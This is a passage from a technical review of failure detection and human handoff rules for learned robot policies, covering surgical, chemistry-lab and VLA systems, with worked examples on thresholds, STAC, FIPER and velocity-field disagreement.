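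Labels are also harder to obtain for a two-way rule. A whole trial can be labelled a success or a failure, but a rule for resuming requires labels for whether the robot would succeed from the current moment onwards, which can't be observed once a person has taken over.

### What the chicken-tissue comparison isolates

The trials on the da Vinci Research Kit compared a fully autonomous robot with two assisted ones, one using variance alone and the other using variance and volatility. Thompson, Jordan and colleagues report that their metric improved success rates and reduced reliance on human interventions by 10% compared with variance alone.

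A person could step in to help both assisted robots, so their advantage over the autonomous robot mostly shows that people can finish the task. The evidence for volatility is the 10% difference in human involvement between the two assisted systems. That difference counts only if both systems missed about the same number of failures, because an engineer can always reduce human involvement by raising the variance threshold and accepting more failures. The cleanest comparison would plot missed failures against human time for each system over a range of thresholds.

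The abstract gives no interval for the 10% reduction and doesn't make clear whether it is relative or in percentage points. If the person had control for 40% of an average trial under variance alone, a 10% relative reduction would bring that down to 36%, and a reduction of 10 percentage points would bring it to 30%. If the share varied between trials with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would, by a standard calculation, need about 390 trials per system for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference, and about 63 for the larger. Repeating each tissue setup under both systems would reduce these numbers by an amount that depends on how similar the repeated trials were.

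"Reliance" could also refer to the number of handoffs or to their total length, and one can rise while the other falls. One 30-second intervention takes more time than three 9-second ones. But if the person needs 5 seconds to get oriented before each intervention, the single one takes 35 seconds and the three take 42 in total.

The comparison also does not show that the extra information has to come from a gradient. The classifier might have improved as much with the variance slope, or with the average variance over small random shifts of the input.

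### The price of a missed failure

Whether a handoff rule is good depends on the relative cost of its two kinds of error. Thompson, Koe and colleagues had expressed both in terms of failures. A needless request matters in their formula because it takes a person's attention away from another patient or robot, which might then come to harm. With $p$ as the probability that a needless request causes a failure elsewhere, the quantity to minimise is

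$$\text{missed failures}+p\times\text{needless requests}$$

A missed failure is therefore as bad as $1/p$ needless requests. The following table applies this to the 40 earlier trials, using needless requests as the unit.

| Rule | Missed failures | Needless requests | Cost if a missed failure counts as 3 | Counts as 7 | Counts as 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot never asks | 21 | 0 | 63 | 147 | 315 |
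| Positional threshold | 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Both thresholds | 1 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Person does every trial | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Using both thresholds avoids one missed failure but adds five needless requests, so the positional threshold alone is better only if a missed failure is less bad than five needless requests. If a missed failure is worse than ten needless requests, it is better for the person to do every trial, assuming the person always succeeds.

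Full teleoperation scores better unless $p$, the chance that a needless request causes a failure elsewhere, is above 10%. That seems high for a brief interruption, so under this formula a hospital would usually do best never to use the robot autonomously. This is because the formula leaves out the surgeon's time, and saving that time is much of the case for automation. VAD-Net's separate cost $c_h$ can include it. Neither formula includes a penalty for necessary requests, although they also take up the person's time.

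The break-even points also depend on how often the robot fails. It would have failed in more than half of these trials, many of which were deliberately difficult. If it failed in only 10% of cases and the thresholds kept the same error rates, there would be many more chances to make a needless request and fewer to miss a failure. The break-even points would then rise from 5 and 10 to about 50 and 100. A hospital with a more reliable robot would need to weigh failures much more heavily to justify the more cautious rule.

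People fail at these tasks too. If the person failed in 5% of the trials they took over, full teleoperation would produce 2 failures in 40 trials, and using both thresholds about 2.5. The break-even point between them would rise from 10 to about 22. With a human failure rate above one in eleven, the thresholds would give fewer failures as well as fewer needless requests. (This assumes that people fail equally often on easy and difficult tissue, which is unlikely.)

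All of these figures are based on small counts. The case for using both thresholds depends on a single bovine trial that the rotational threshold caught and the positional threshold missed. If both had missed it, the positional threshold alone would be the better choice, however heavily missed trials were weighted.

### A suturing system with alarms but no handoffs

Empleo and colleagues designed a system that returns control to the surgeon when the situation looks unfamiliar. Its task is to insert a suturing needle into a practice pad in a simulator. The system uses an ensemble of diffusion policies, which generate actions by repeatedly refining random noise. The policies learned from about 100 demonstrations by a scripted expert with access to the needle's exact position. Each policy receives the endoscope image and the arm's position and proposes eight steps. The robot carries out four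 of the eight before the policies propose again.

At each step, the system measures uncertainty as the largest entry, ignoring signs, in the covariance matrix of the proposed actions. This matrix contains the variance of each action component and the covariance of each pair, which measures how the two vary together. The largest entry is always a variance, because the covariance of two components cannot exceed the larger of their variances. The system therefore uses the variance of the component the policies disagree on most.

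Calibration runs under familiar conditions give a normal range for this number. At each later step, a likelihood ratio test checks whether the new value fits that range, with a significance level of 5%. This error rate applies to each step, not to the whole operation. If the steps were independent, a run of 70 familiar steps would have a 97% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive steps resemble each other, so the true figure should be lower, but a surgeon can't work out from the 5% alone how many needless requests to expect.

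Empleo and colleagues tested four disturbances:

| Disturbance | Runs | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped at step 8 | 12 | At step 30 |
| Camera at a poor angle | 8 | Throughout the runs |
| Pad moved before insertion | 9 | Only for some movements |
| Pad moved after insertion | 27 | Around step 70 |

The 22-step delay after the needle drop is a serious weakness. Empleo and colleagues suggest it arose because the pad or gripper mostly hid the needle from the camera. The weak response to early pad movements is more reasonable, because a moved pad often looks like another starting position from the training data, and the policy can adapt to it.

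The detector also had the advantage of using the highest uncertainty across all the repeated runs for each disturbance, whereas a surgeon would have only one run in an actual operation. In that run, the alarm could easily come later or not at all.

The system displayed its alarms but never acted on them, so that the policy's behaviour after each disturbance would be visible. The tests therefore show whether uncertainty rises, but not whether a surgeon could take over in time or how often alarms would be unnecessary. Some may have been unnecessary, because the policy kept making corrective movements after the camera or the pad moved.

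A separate safety filter, called a control barrier function, could limit the damage before a handoff. It adjusts any commanded velocity that would take the needle tip outside an ellipsoid around the wound, whether or not the policies agree, and it can stay active while the surgeon has control. Empleo and colleagues could test it only on a recorded movement, because the simulator's control loop was too slow. The filter also protects only against dangers that an engineer can describe as a forbidden region, so it doesn't protect against a dropped needle.

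### A chemistry robot with a rule-based backup

The laboratory chemistry system in *SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) does carry out its handoffs, but to a rule-based controller rather than a person. This controller moves through fixed phases, such as approaching and grasping, with programmed conditions for starting and ending each one. It is slower than the learned policy, but the handoff doesn't have to allow time for a person to become alert.

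The ensemble has up to 15 recurrent networks, which keep a memory of recent steps. Each learned from a different random quarter of 4,000 demonstrations, which software had generated from 10 human demonstrations. Training on different data should make the networks more varied than different starting weights alone would. Their input is 29 numbers describing the positions and movements of the arm and the object, with no camera images.

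Jones and colleagues ran the ensemble without intervention and recorded the variances from successful runs, separately for each of seven action components. They smoothed each set of variances into a continuous distribution and set a threshold at its 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. The method flags a component when its variance exceeds the threshold in at least eight of the last nine or ten steps, depending on the task. The backup takes over when more than two components are flagged. At 50 decisions per second, a handover requires about 0.15 seconds of sustained disagreement.

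Without the persistence requirement, one crossing was enough to flag a component, and the F1 score for detecting failed runs was 0.67 on all three tasks. An alarm that went off in every run would get the same score if half the runs failed, so the rule was probably not distinguishing failures from successes at all. Requiring eight crossings raised the score to between 0.87 and 0.91.

The next table gives success rates from three sets of 100 simulated attempts per setting. The 90th percentile is the most cautious threshold.

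| Task | One network | Ten networks, no switching | Ten, 90th percentile | Ten, 95th percentile | Ten, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a vial or beaker | 75.7% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Move it to another instrument | 67.7% | 69.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 86.4% |
| Insert a vial into a rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 58.0% |

Switching helped most in the second task. In the other two, more of the improvement came from averaging the actions of the ensemble's ten networks than from switching, and averaging doesn't require measuring uncertainty.

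As in the surgical trials, it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from the switching rule and how much from the backup. Jones and colleagues don't report how often the backup succeeds when it does the whole task. If it succeeds 97% of the time, the robot could match the best result in the second task by using the backup from the start, and the learned policy would contribute only speed. A rule that switched at random equally often would also be a useful baseline.

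The insertion results show that a good backup isn't enough. A vial released at an angle often toppled out of the rack, and the backup couldn't undo that. Sometimes a vial was slightly misplaced, but the variance never crossed its threshold. With ten networks and switching, the robot still dropped the object or tilted it by more than 45° in 25–29% of insertion attempts, depending on the threshold.

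A handoff can also cause an accident. In the lifting task, the system sometimes switched at a bad moment, and the backup tipped the object over. The ensemble on its own had mostly failed by running out of time, often without starting to grasp. In a chemistry laboratory, a spill would be worse than a timeout, even if each counts as one failure.

### Rapid switching

When a system can transfer control in both directions, small fluctuations in a score that stays near the boundary can switch control back and forth, even if nothing about the task has changed.

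In the camera-noise example from the previous section, a variance of 20 mm² fluctuates by about 6 mm² between scans of motionless tissue. If the boundary is also at 20 mm² and the errors are independent, each scan is equally likely to fall on either side, so control switches between robot and human on half of all scans.

One common remedy is hysteresis, where the threshold for requesting help is higher than the threshold for resuming. If the robot asks for help above 32 mm² and resumes below 8 mm², each limit is two standard deviations from 20 mm², and a scan causes a switch only about 2% of the time. However, the person then keeps control until the variance falls below 8 mm², even if the robot could already cope at 15 mm². Requiring several threshold crossings in a row, as in SAFE-CHEM, also suppresses noise but delays every genuine alarm.

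Fluctuations in variance grow with volatility, so a classifier that uses volatility can trigger a request for human help where a variance threshold would be unstable. Volatility also fluctuates, so the classifier still needs hysteresis.

### Whether the operator is ready

Either the person or the robot can decide when the person intervenes. A person who makes that decision has to watch the robot continuously and predict its next movement. If the robot asks for help instead, the person can do other work in the meantime but may know little about the situation when the request arrives. Thompson, Koe and colleagues chose to have the robot ask because constant monitoring is a heavy burden.

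The amount of work this saves depends on both the alarm and the robot's failure rate. With the positional threshold, the surgical robot asked for help in 23 of 40 trials. If one person supervised two such robots that started together and ran into difficulty independently, both would ask for help in about 33% of paired trials. A perfect alarm would reduce this only to 28%, because the robot needed help in 21 of the 40 trials.

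In the surgical trials, the robot asked for help after its first movement and could wait for an answer, so a slow response mainly caused a delay. A robot carrying a beaker or pulling a needle through tissue may not always be able to stop safely. It needs a safe holding action for the interval between the request and the person's first movement, which the uncertainty measure doesn't provide.

The person must also be ready to return control, because the robot's score might cross the boundary while they are halfway through a correction. Thompson, Koe and colleagues did not study when people feel confident giving control back and left that question for future work. The robot could offer to resume and wait for the person's consent, which would avoid interrupting a correction but add another decision to the person's workload.

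### Thresholds on a new task

A rule that works on one task can fail on another even if the policy stays the same, as the surgical robot's positional threshold did in the two-arm task. A support vector machine has the same problem, because its weights also come from labelled examples of particular tasks. Adapting it to a new task also means refitting weights for four inputs instead of a single threshold.

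SAFE-CHEM's results suggest how much recalibration this could involve. Jones and colleagues set the variance thresholds separately for each task, but with ten networks the best percentile still differed between tasks: the 99th for lifting, the 95th for moving an object and the 90th for insertion. For lifting, though, the 95th worked almost as well as the 99th. Recalibrating the variance is therefore not enough to decide how cautious the robot should be, because that also depends on how well the policy and the backup perform.

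The normal level of disagreement also changes during a task. In the chemistry tasks that involved lifting or moving an object, variance was highest during grasping, but when the robot inserted a vial, it was highest near the end. Empleo and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in suturing, where demonstrations approach the entry point along many paths and then converge. A single threshold for the whole run could be too strict during the approach and too lenient at the entry point, where an error matters most. Separate thresholds for each phase would help, but each would need its own calibration runs, and the robot would have to identify the current phase correctly even when the task is going wrong.

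## Consistency between a policy's successive action predictions

An ensemble requires several trained models, but many current policies generate actions from random noise, so a single model can propose many different movements for the same observation. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) measures how much these proposals change from one prediction to the next and raises an alarm when the total change becomes large. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), gives the full method.

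### Different action chunks from one observation

A diffusion policy refines random noise into an action chunk over many steps. At each step, it uses the robot's observation to estimate the remaining noise and removes some of it. Agia's policies took 100 steps. A flow-matching policy learns which way to move from any point between noise and action, and follows those directions to a finished chunk. The flow-matching policies in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) took 16 steps. With either method, different starting noise can lead to a different chunk, so running the policy 256 times on one observation gives a sample of the movements it might make.

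All these samples come from the same weights, so their spread is aleatoric, as in the post example. Measuring epistemic uncertainty would still require several trained policies, as Agia notes.

Successive chunks overlap because the policy predicts a new chunk before the robot has finished the old one. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, Agia's policy predicted 16 steps and the robot executed eight, so the last eight steps of the old chunk covered the same moments as the first eight of the new one. The new chunk draws on a fresh observation, so a large difference between the overlapping steps suggests that the situation didn't develop as the old prediction implied. Agia hypothesizes that such differences go along with failure.

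### How STAC adds up the changes

Agia and colleagues call their measure STAC, for statistical temporal action consistency. Let $\bar\pi_t$ be the distribution of the overlapping actions predicted at step $t$, and $\tilde\pi_{t+k}$ the distribution for the same moments predicted $k$ steps later. After $j$ rounds of prediction, at $t=jk$, the score is

$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

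where $\hat D$ is a distance between two sets of samples. One choice is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\hat D=\mathbb E[\kappa(a,a')]+\mathbb E[\kappa(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb E[\kappa(a,b)],\qquad \kappa(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are old samples, $b$ and $b'$ are new ones, and $\kappa$ is a similarity function that equals 1 for identical actions and approaches 0 for very different ones. The distance is zero when old and new samples are as similar to each other as samples within each group are.

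For a robot approaching a post, with $\beta=100$ mm² and invented sideways movements, the distances are:

| What happens | Old samples | New samples | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides remain open | Half 10 mm left, half 10 mm right | The same | 0 |
| Small correction | All 10 mm right | All 12 mm right | 0.08 |
| Policy settles on a side | Half left, half right | All 10 mm right | 0.49 |
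| Policy changes sides | All 10 mm right | All 10 mm left | 1.96 |

A rollout that settles on a side and then makes six small corrections has a total of about 0.96. One that changes sides three times reaches 5.9. An alarm threshold of 2 would separate them.

STAC is closely related to the variance slope, though Agia and colleagues don't call it a second-order measure. Both compare successive predictions, but STAC measures change in the whole distribution, while the slope measures only change in its spread. When the policy changes sides, the variance is zero before and after, so the slope is zero. When the policy settles on a side, the variance falls by 100 mm², which would count as a good sign under the surgical robot's rule, but STAC adds 0.49 to the total.

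### Tests on erratic failures

Agia tested STAC on Push-T and two other tasks in which the robot tended to fail erratically. In the simulated Close Box task, two mobile arms fold down a box's three lids, and many test boxes had unfamiliar proportions. In Push Chair, a real robot tucks a chair under a table. The results table compares STAC with the variance of the samples and with a simpler consistency check, the distance from the old chunk to the most similar new sample.

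| Signal | Close Box: failures caught | Close Box: false alarms in successful runs | Push Chair: failures caught (of 10) | Push Chair: false alarms (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 8 | 1 |
| Variance of samples | 26% | 4% | 6 | 1 |
| Distance to most similar sample | 100% | 23% | 7 | 2 |

The Push Chair test used a version of STAC based on KL divergence. On Push-T, where the robot can push the block in many ways, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures.

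STAC also rarely raised an alarm just because a box was unfamiliar. The policy closed 41% of the boxes with unfamiliar proportions, and STAC raised a false alarm in 7% of those successes. Three alarms that measure how unfamiliar an observation is went off in all of the successes.

The alarms came fairly late, on average 14.7 seconds into a 24-second task in failed runs on the unfamiliar boxes. This is partly because the score is a running total, which can pick up slight but constant jitter that no single distance would reveal, but takes time to grow. The total also grows with the length of the run, and failed runs tend to last longer. When Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sums over a recent window, the totals could be more accurate, but they caught failures much later, and mostly because those runs were longer. Run length can't explain STAC's advantage over the other signals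 in Agia's tests, though, because Agia summed those in the same way. A running total also never falls, so in a handoff it can't indicate that the robot is ready to resume work.

The interval between predictions also affects how many failures are detected. On Push-T, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot predicted again after eight steps, 78% after four and 61% after two. Little changes in two steps, so successive predictions look alike even in a failing run. A threshold set for one interval therefore shouldn't carry over to another.

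Sampling up to 256 chunks per prediction takes a lot of computation for a large policy, and two later methods compare only the chunks the robot would generate anyway. *ActProbe* (2026) uses the average squared difference between the overlapping parts and the size of the predicted movements. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) divides the difference by the robot's average speed, because a given mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. It also smooths the result heavily, because policies change plans in successful runs too. The false alarms from Agia's simpler consistency check show why smoothing might be necessary, since single chunks can differ just because the policy sampled another good path.

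### Setting the threshold from successful rollouts

STAC's distances have no natural unit, so the threshold has to come from data. Agia uses conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that requires no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. It works as follows:

1. Collect $M$ successful rollouts under normal conditions, for example 50.
2. Record the final STAC total of each.
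3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\delta$, for example 5%.
4. Sort the totals and take number $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$ from the bottom. Here $51\times0.95=48.45$, which rounds up to the 49th lowest.
5. In later rollouts, raise an alarm as soon as the running total exceeds that value.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its total is equally likely to rank in any of 51 places relative to the 50 earlier totals. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/51, or about 3.9%.

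The method uses a single number per rollout because successive steps of one rollout resemble each other and can't count as independent examples. Since the total never falls, a rollout that crosses the threshold at any moment also ends above it. The 5% limit therefore covers the whole rollout, whereas the suturing system's 5% applied to each step.

With a small calibration set, the method can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. A 5% target requires at least 19 rollouts. With only ten, the formula sets the threshold at the 11th lowest total, which doesn't exist. The Push Chair threshold came from ten rollouts, so the strongest possible guarantee is a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

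The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, so the true false-alarm rate for any one set can exceed the target. For sets of 50 and a 5% target, the true rate is above 5% for about 28% of sets and above 10% for about 3%, by a standard calculation.

### Limits of the guarantee

The procedure uses no failed rollouts, so it can't guarantee that it will detect failures. It also doesn't limit false alarms when the robot succeeds under new conditions. Lee and Har state the same restriction for their conformal threshold, and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists ordinary changes in conditions, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operator behaviour.

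Agia removed calibration rollouts in which the robot succeeded but moved unacceptably, for instance with jitter. This keeps STAC sensitive to jitter, but the false-alarm limit then doesn't cover jittery successes. Expert demonstrations were a poor substitute for rollouts. A policy visits states that the expert didn't, and a threshold based on demonstrations caused many more false alarms.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, measured how often such thresholds meet their targets. They applied several calibration methods to one failure detector's scores across 14 splits of a set of simulated tasks. The conformal method they credit to Agia and colleagues met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks, which is roughly what a guarantee about averages allows. On new tasks,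 it met the target in at most 21% of runs.

Their own calibration uses both failed and successful rollouts and sets targets for false alarms and for failures caught in time. Where it produced a threshold, both targets held in every run on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm target held in 40–86% of runs on new ones. For 4 to 7 of the 14 divisions, depending on the target, it returned no threshold because the detector wasn't good enough. Users can therefore learn that a detector is inadequate before relying on it, but the calibration requires someone to collect and label failures.

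### Entropy combined with novelty

FIPER, a system from Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if the policy's samples scatter and the observation looks unfamiliar at the same time. It measures each condition with a first-order score and sums each score over a recent window.

The measure of scatter is action-chunk entropy. For each future step in the chunk, FIPER divides the space of possible gripper positions into cells and counts the share $p_c$ of samples in each cell $c$. The entropy of that step is

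$$\hat E=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

and the score is the sum over all steps in the chunk. Three invented sets of eight samples, with cells 2 mm wide, show how entropy differs from variance:

| Sideways positions (mm) | Variance (mm²) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight at 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Four at −9, four at 9 | 81 | 1 |
| −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 21 | 3 |

Two clear paths around a post give the largest variance but a low entropy, and samples scattered across the middle give the largest entropy. Entropy is therefore much less ambiguous than variance at a fork. According to Römer and colleagues, STAC has a related weakness, because its score jumps whenever the policy settles on one of several good options, as in the third row of the STAC example. Entropy still misses some failures if the demonstrations were inconsistent, because the samples then scatter in successful runs too, which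 raises the threshold.

FIPER measures novelty as the distance between the outputs of two small networks that both receive the policy's internal summary of the camera images. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. The outputs therefore nearly match on similar observations but usually don't on unfamiliar ones.

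An unfamiliar observation may be harmless, and samples may scatter briefly in a run that is going well. Requiring both signs at once filters out many of these cases. Römer and colleagues compared this rule with one that raises an alarm on either sign, using five tasks and three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Both signs: failures caught | Both signs: false alarms in successful runs | Either sign: failures caught | Either sign: false alarms in successful runs |
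|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 100% | 95% |
| Conformal, varying over time | 72% | 16% | 98% | 82% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 93% | 57% |

With the threshold in the top row, requiring both signs instead of either one cut false alarms from 95% to 35% of successful runs and still caught 91% of failures. The either-sign rule barely worked as a detector because it flagged nearly every run, on average after 2% of the maximum time. The average was 30% when both signs were required.

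If failures and successes are equally common, the either-sign rule is better only when a missed failure is more than about seven times as bad as a needless request for help. In that case, a person might as well do every task, because the robot would ask for help with nearly all of them.

The 91% result has no conformal guarantee because its threshold treats each moment separately, which gives a long run many chances to cross it. With the two conformal thresholds, which do have a guarantee, the combined rule caught only 59–72% of failures. Its false-alarm rates of 13–16% also exceeded the 1–10% targets. Römer and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to the altered conditions in many test runs, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also trained the novelty networks on the same rollouts they used to set the thresholds. The networks would match unusually well on those rollouts, making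 the novelty threshold too low, and Römer and colleagues suggest that separate rollouts might help.

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78% across the five tasks, compared with 74% for entropy alone, 67% for novelty alone and 68% for STAC. On Push-T, FIPER and STAC tied at 71%, but STAC caught 49% of failures with false alarms in 7% of successes, while FIPER caught 98% of failures with false alarms in 56% of successes. This version of STAC used a recent window instead of the running total, which may be why it did worse than in Agia's Push-T test. Römer and colleagues picked the window and threshold type that gave each method its best results on these same tasks, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

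In one of the real tasks, a robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel. In some runs, the experimenters had twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The difference became visible only when the robot laid down one end and the rope sprang back. FIPER flagged all ten failures on this task, including the two caused by twisting.

### A policy that is consistently wrong

A policy can fail without changing its plan. If every sample at every step goes 10 mm to the right, STAC's total stays at zero, even if the right side is blocked.

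Agia tested this with Cover Object, a simulated task in which two arms pull a cloth over an object. Moving the object beyond the positions in the training data reduced the policy's success rate from 98% to 3%, usually because the arms let go of the cloth too early. They did so smoothly, and STAC caught only 12% of the failures. In a second set of Close Box runs, where the policy often stalled or drifted away, STAC missed 35% of the failures.

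Entropy is also low in such cases, since the samples all agree. FIPER's combined rule requires both signs, so it would not raise an alarm even if the observation looked very unfamiliar. The either-sign rule could catch the failure through novelty, but it also raises many false alarms. Römer and colleagues didn't test confident failures separately, so how often this happens in their tasks is unknown.

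Agia and colleagues responded by adding a second monitor that checks progress on the task. A general-purpose vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. They instruct it to write questions about the movements in the video, answer them, judge whether the robot can still finish in time, and end with "ok" or "failure". The monitor needs the video, because models given only single images of the Close Box task flagged at least 93% of successful runs as failures.

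The full system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either STAC or the progress monitor does. An either-alarm rule makes more sense here than in FIPER because the two monitors detect different kinds of failure. Agia and colleagues found that adding the progress monitor raised the detection rate for failures without erratic movement from less than half to 93%, and raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

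That result depended on Agia choosing the better model for each task. GPT-4o worked well on Close Box but flagged 95% of successful Cover Object runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked better on Cover Object but flagged 69% of successful Close Box runs. For Cover Object, Agia also took a majority vote over three versions of the instructions. Anyone using the system on a new task would need labelled rollouts to choose a model. These were 2024 models, and Agia expects more capable ones to reduce the differences.

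The progress monitor was also slow, with GPT-4o taking an average of 14 seconds to answer, and Agia consulted it only twice per rollout. Agia considers this acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent help. But on the stalled and drifting Close Box runs, the monitor's own alarm came an average of 22 seconds into the 24-second task, which would leave a person almost no time to complete it.

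## Disagreement in large vision-language-action policies

Sampling repeatedly from one policy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and comparing a policy's successive predictions misses failures in which the policy never changes its plan. Disagreement between separately trained policies could reveal some of those failures. But VLA policies have half a billion to several billion parameters, and few laboratories can afford to train five of them for comparison. Researchers have tried three cheaper options: fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained policy, making small random changes to a single policy's weights, and measuring how far an input lies from the training data.

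### How flow matching generates a movement

Many current VLA policies combine a large pretrained network, which processes the images and the instruction, with a smaller network that generates the movement by flow matching. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take an action chunk $x_1$ from a demonstration and a chunk of random noise $x_0$ of the same size.
2. Pick a number $s$ between 0 and 1, the flow time, and mix the two: $x_s=(1-s)\,x_0+s\,x_1$.
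3. Give the network $x_s$, $s$ and the robot's observation, and train it to output $x_1-x_0$, the direction from the noise to the action.

If the demonstrated movement is 10 mm to the right and the noise is −2 mm, the mixture at $s=0.5$ is 4 mm and the correct output is 12 mm. Other pairs of noise and action give the same mixture, so the network learns the average of their directions, which is the velocity at that point.

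To generate a chunk, the policy starts from fresh noise and typically takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted velocity. All ten steps finish before the arm moves, so flow time is separate from the robot's clock time. In the post example, the velocity is close to straight ahead at first, because the mixture is mostly noise and both sides are still possible. Later the mixture leans to one side, and the velocity points further that way.

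### Comparing velocities instead of finished actions

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, measure how much two copies of a policy disagree about these velocities. They prove that if velocity fields $u^1$ and $u^2$ generate the action distributions $p^1$ and $p^2$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb E_{x_s\sim p^1_s}\big[\lVert u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\rVert^2\big]\,ds$$

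The left side is the KL divergence, which Thompson, Koe and colleagues used to compare successful and failed surgical trials. It is zero at $s=0$ because both copies start from the same noise distribution. As $s$ increases, it grows at a rate equal to the average product of the difference between the copies' velocities and the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities. For mixtures along straight lines, the gradient difference is $s/(1-s)$ times the velocity difference. The product is therefore $s/(1-s)$ times the squared velocity difference, and integrating its average over $s$ gives the KL divergence.

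In practice, one copy generates a chunk in its usual ten steps. At each step, the other copy receives the same unfinished chunk and predicts its own velocity, and the score adds the weighted squared difference. The copies then swap roles, and the score averages the results over several samples of starting noise. The weights rise from 0 at the first step to 1 at the sixth and 9 at the tenth, so the last step alone carries 47% of the total weight. (The weight would be infinite at $s=1$, but the ten steps never evaluate it there.)

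The post shows that comparing finished actions can exaggerate how much two copies of a policy differ. Suppose two identical copies each go 10 mm left half the time and 10 mm right half the time. If each copy starts from its own noise, half of all pairs end up 20 mm apart, so the average distance is 10 mm even though the copies are identical. Starting both from the same noise fixes this, but a tiny difference between the copies can still send them to opposite sides when the noise is near the dividing line. Velocity-field disagreement avoids both problems because it always compares the copies on the same unfinished chunk.

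The KL divergence also depends on how precise the policies are. For two bell curves of equal width, a 2 mm difference between their centres gives a divergence of 2 if each policy's actions have a standard deviation of 1 mm, but only 0.02 if it is 10 mm. Ensemble variance would be the same in both cases. But if one copy always passes an obstacle on the left and the other always passes it on the right, the KL divergence is very large even though both plans are good.

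### Ranking tasks

Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained policy twice on the same demonstrations in different random orders. They measured how much the two resulting policies disagreed at the start of ten long household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and compared this with how often the policy completed each task. This tests calibration only in the sense of whether tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates. The table shows the rank correlation with its sign reversed, so 1 means success always falls as uncertainty rises.

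| Policy | Parameters | Velocity-field disagreement | Final actions, same noise | Final actions, separate noise | Action-chunk entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 550 million | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| X-VLA | 900 million | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| FastWAM | 6 billion | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.12 | −0.29 |

FastWAM is a world-action model, which learns to predict future video along with the robot's actions. As in the post example, comparing final actions works better with the same noise than with separate noise, and comparing velocities works best. But each correlation is based on a ranking of only ten tasks, and FastWAM's had a standard deviation of 0.17 across training runs.

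A variance estimated from only two copies has a standard error of 141% of its true value, by the formula for sampling noise. Averaging over a whole action chunk and many starting scenes reduces that noise, and larger ensembles ranked SmolVLA's tasks about as well as two copies did. But more copies might not reveal shared mistakes, because all of them inherit what the original policy learned in pretraining, much as the five heads of the ANYmal simulator shared one trunk.

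### Detecting failures during a run

For failure detection, Römer and colleagues set conformal thresholds from successful runs, aiming to limit false alarms to about 10% of successes. Balanced accuracy averaged 72% across three settings, 8 percentage points above the best alternative, logpZO, which detects unfamiliar observations.

| Setting | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Balanced accuracy | Best other method in that setting |
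|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 38% | 11% | 64% | 55% |
| LIBERO-Plus (disturbed LIBERO tasks) | 92% | 34% | 79% | 75% |
| Three tasks on a real arm | 60% | 13% | 73% | 70% |

The 8-point lead arose partly because no alternative did well in every setting. Against the best alternative in each setting, the lead was 9, 4 and 3 points. On the real arm, velocity-field disagreement caught 86% of failures when the robot placed a bowl on a plate but only 30% when it put a toy brick in a drawer. Its alarms came about halfway through the maximum running time. The logpZO detector raised alarms earlier, after about 14% of that time, but raised false alarms in about half of the successful runs.

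The added computation is modest because the robot's own policy has already calculated its velocities. The second copy has to process the observation and predict velocities at only a few of the same points. On the real-robot tasks, where SmolVLA took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk, the costs were:

| Comparison | Balanced accuracy | Added time per chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Three other copies, four flow times, eight samples | 78% | 251 ms |
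| One other copy, four flow times, eight samples | 73% | 89 ms |
| One other copy, one flow time, one sample | 70% | 32 ms |
| One randomly altered copy, one flow time, one sample | 68% | 29 ms |

Late flow times were the most informative. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) found the reverse for a score computed from a single policy's flow field. As objects moved further from their usual positions, this score rose most at the earliest flow time tested, 0.5. The two results are compatible because a single policy's flow field contains no disagreement between models. The best flow time for one score may therefore not suit another.

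### Random changes to one policy's weights

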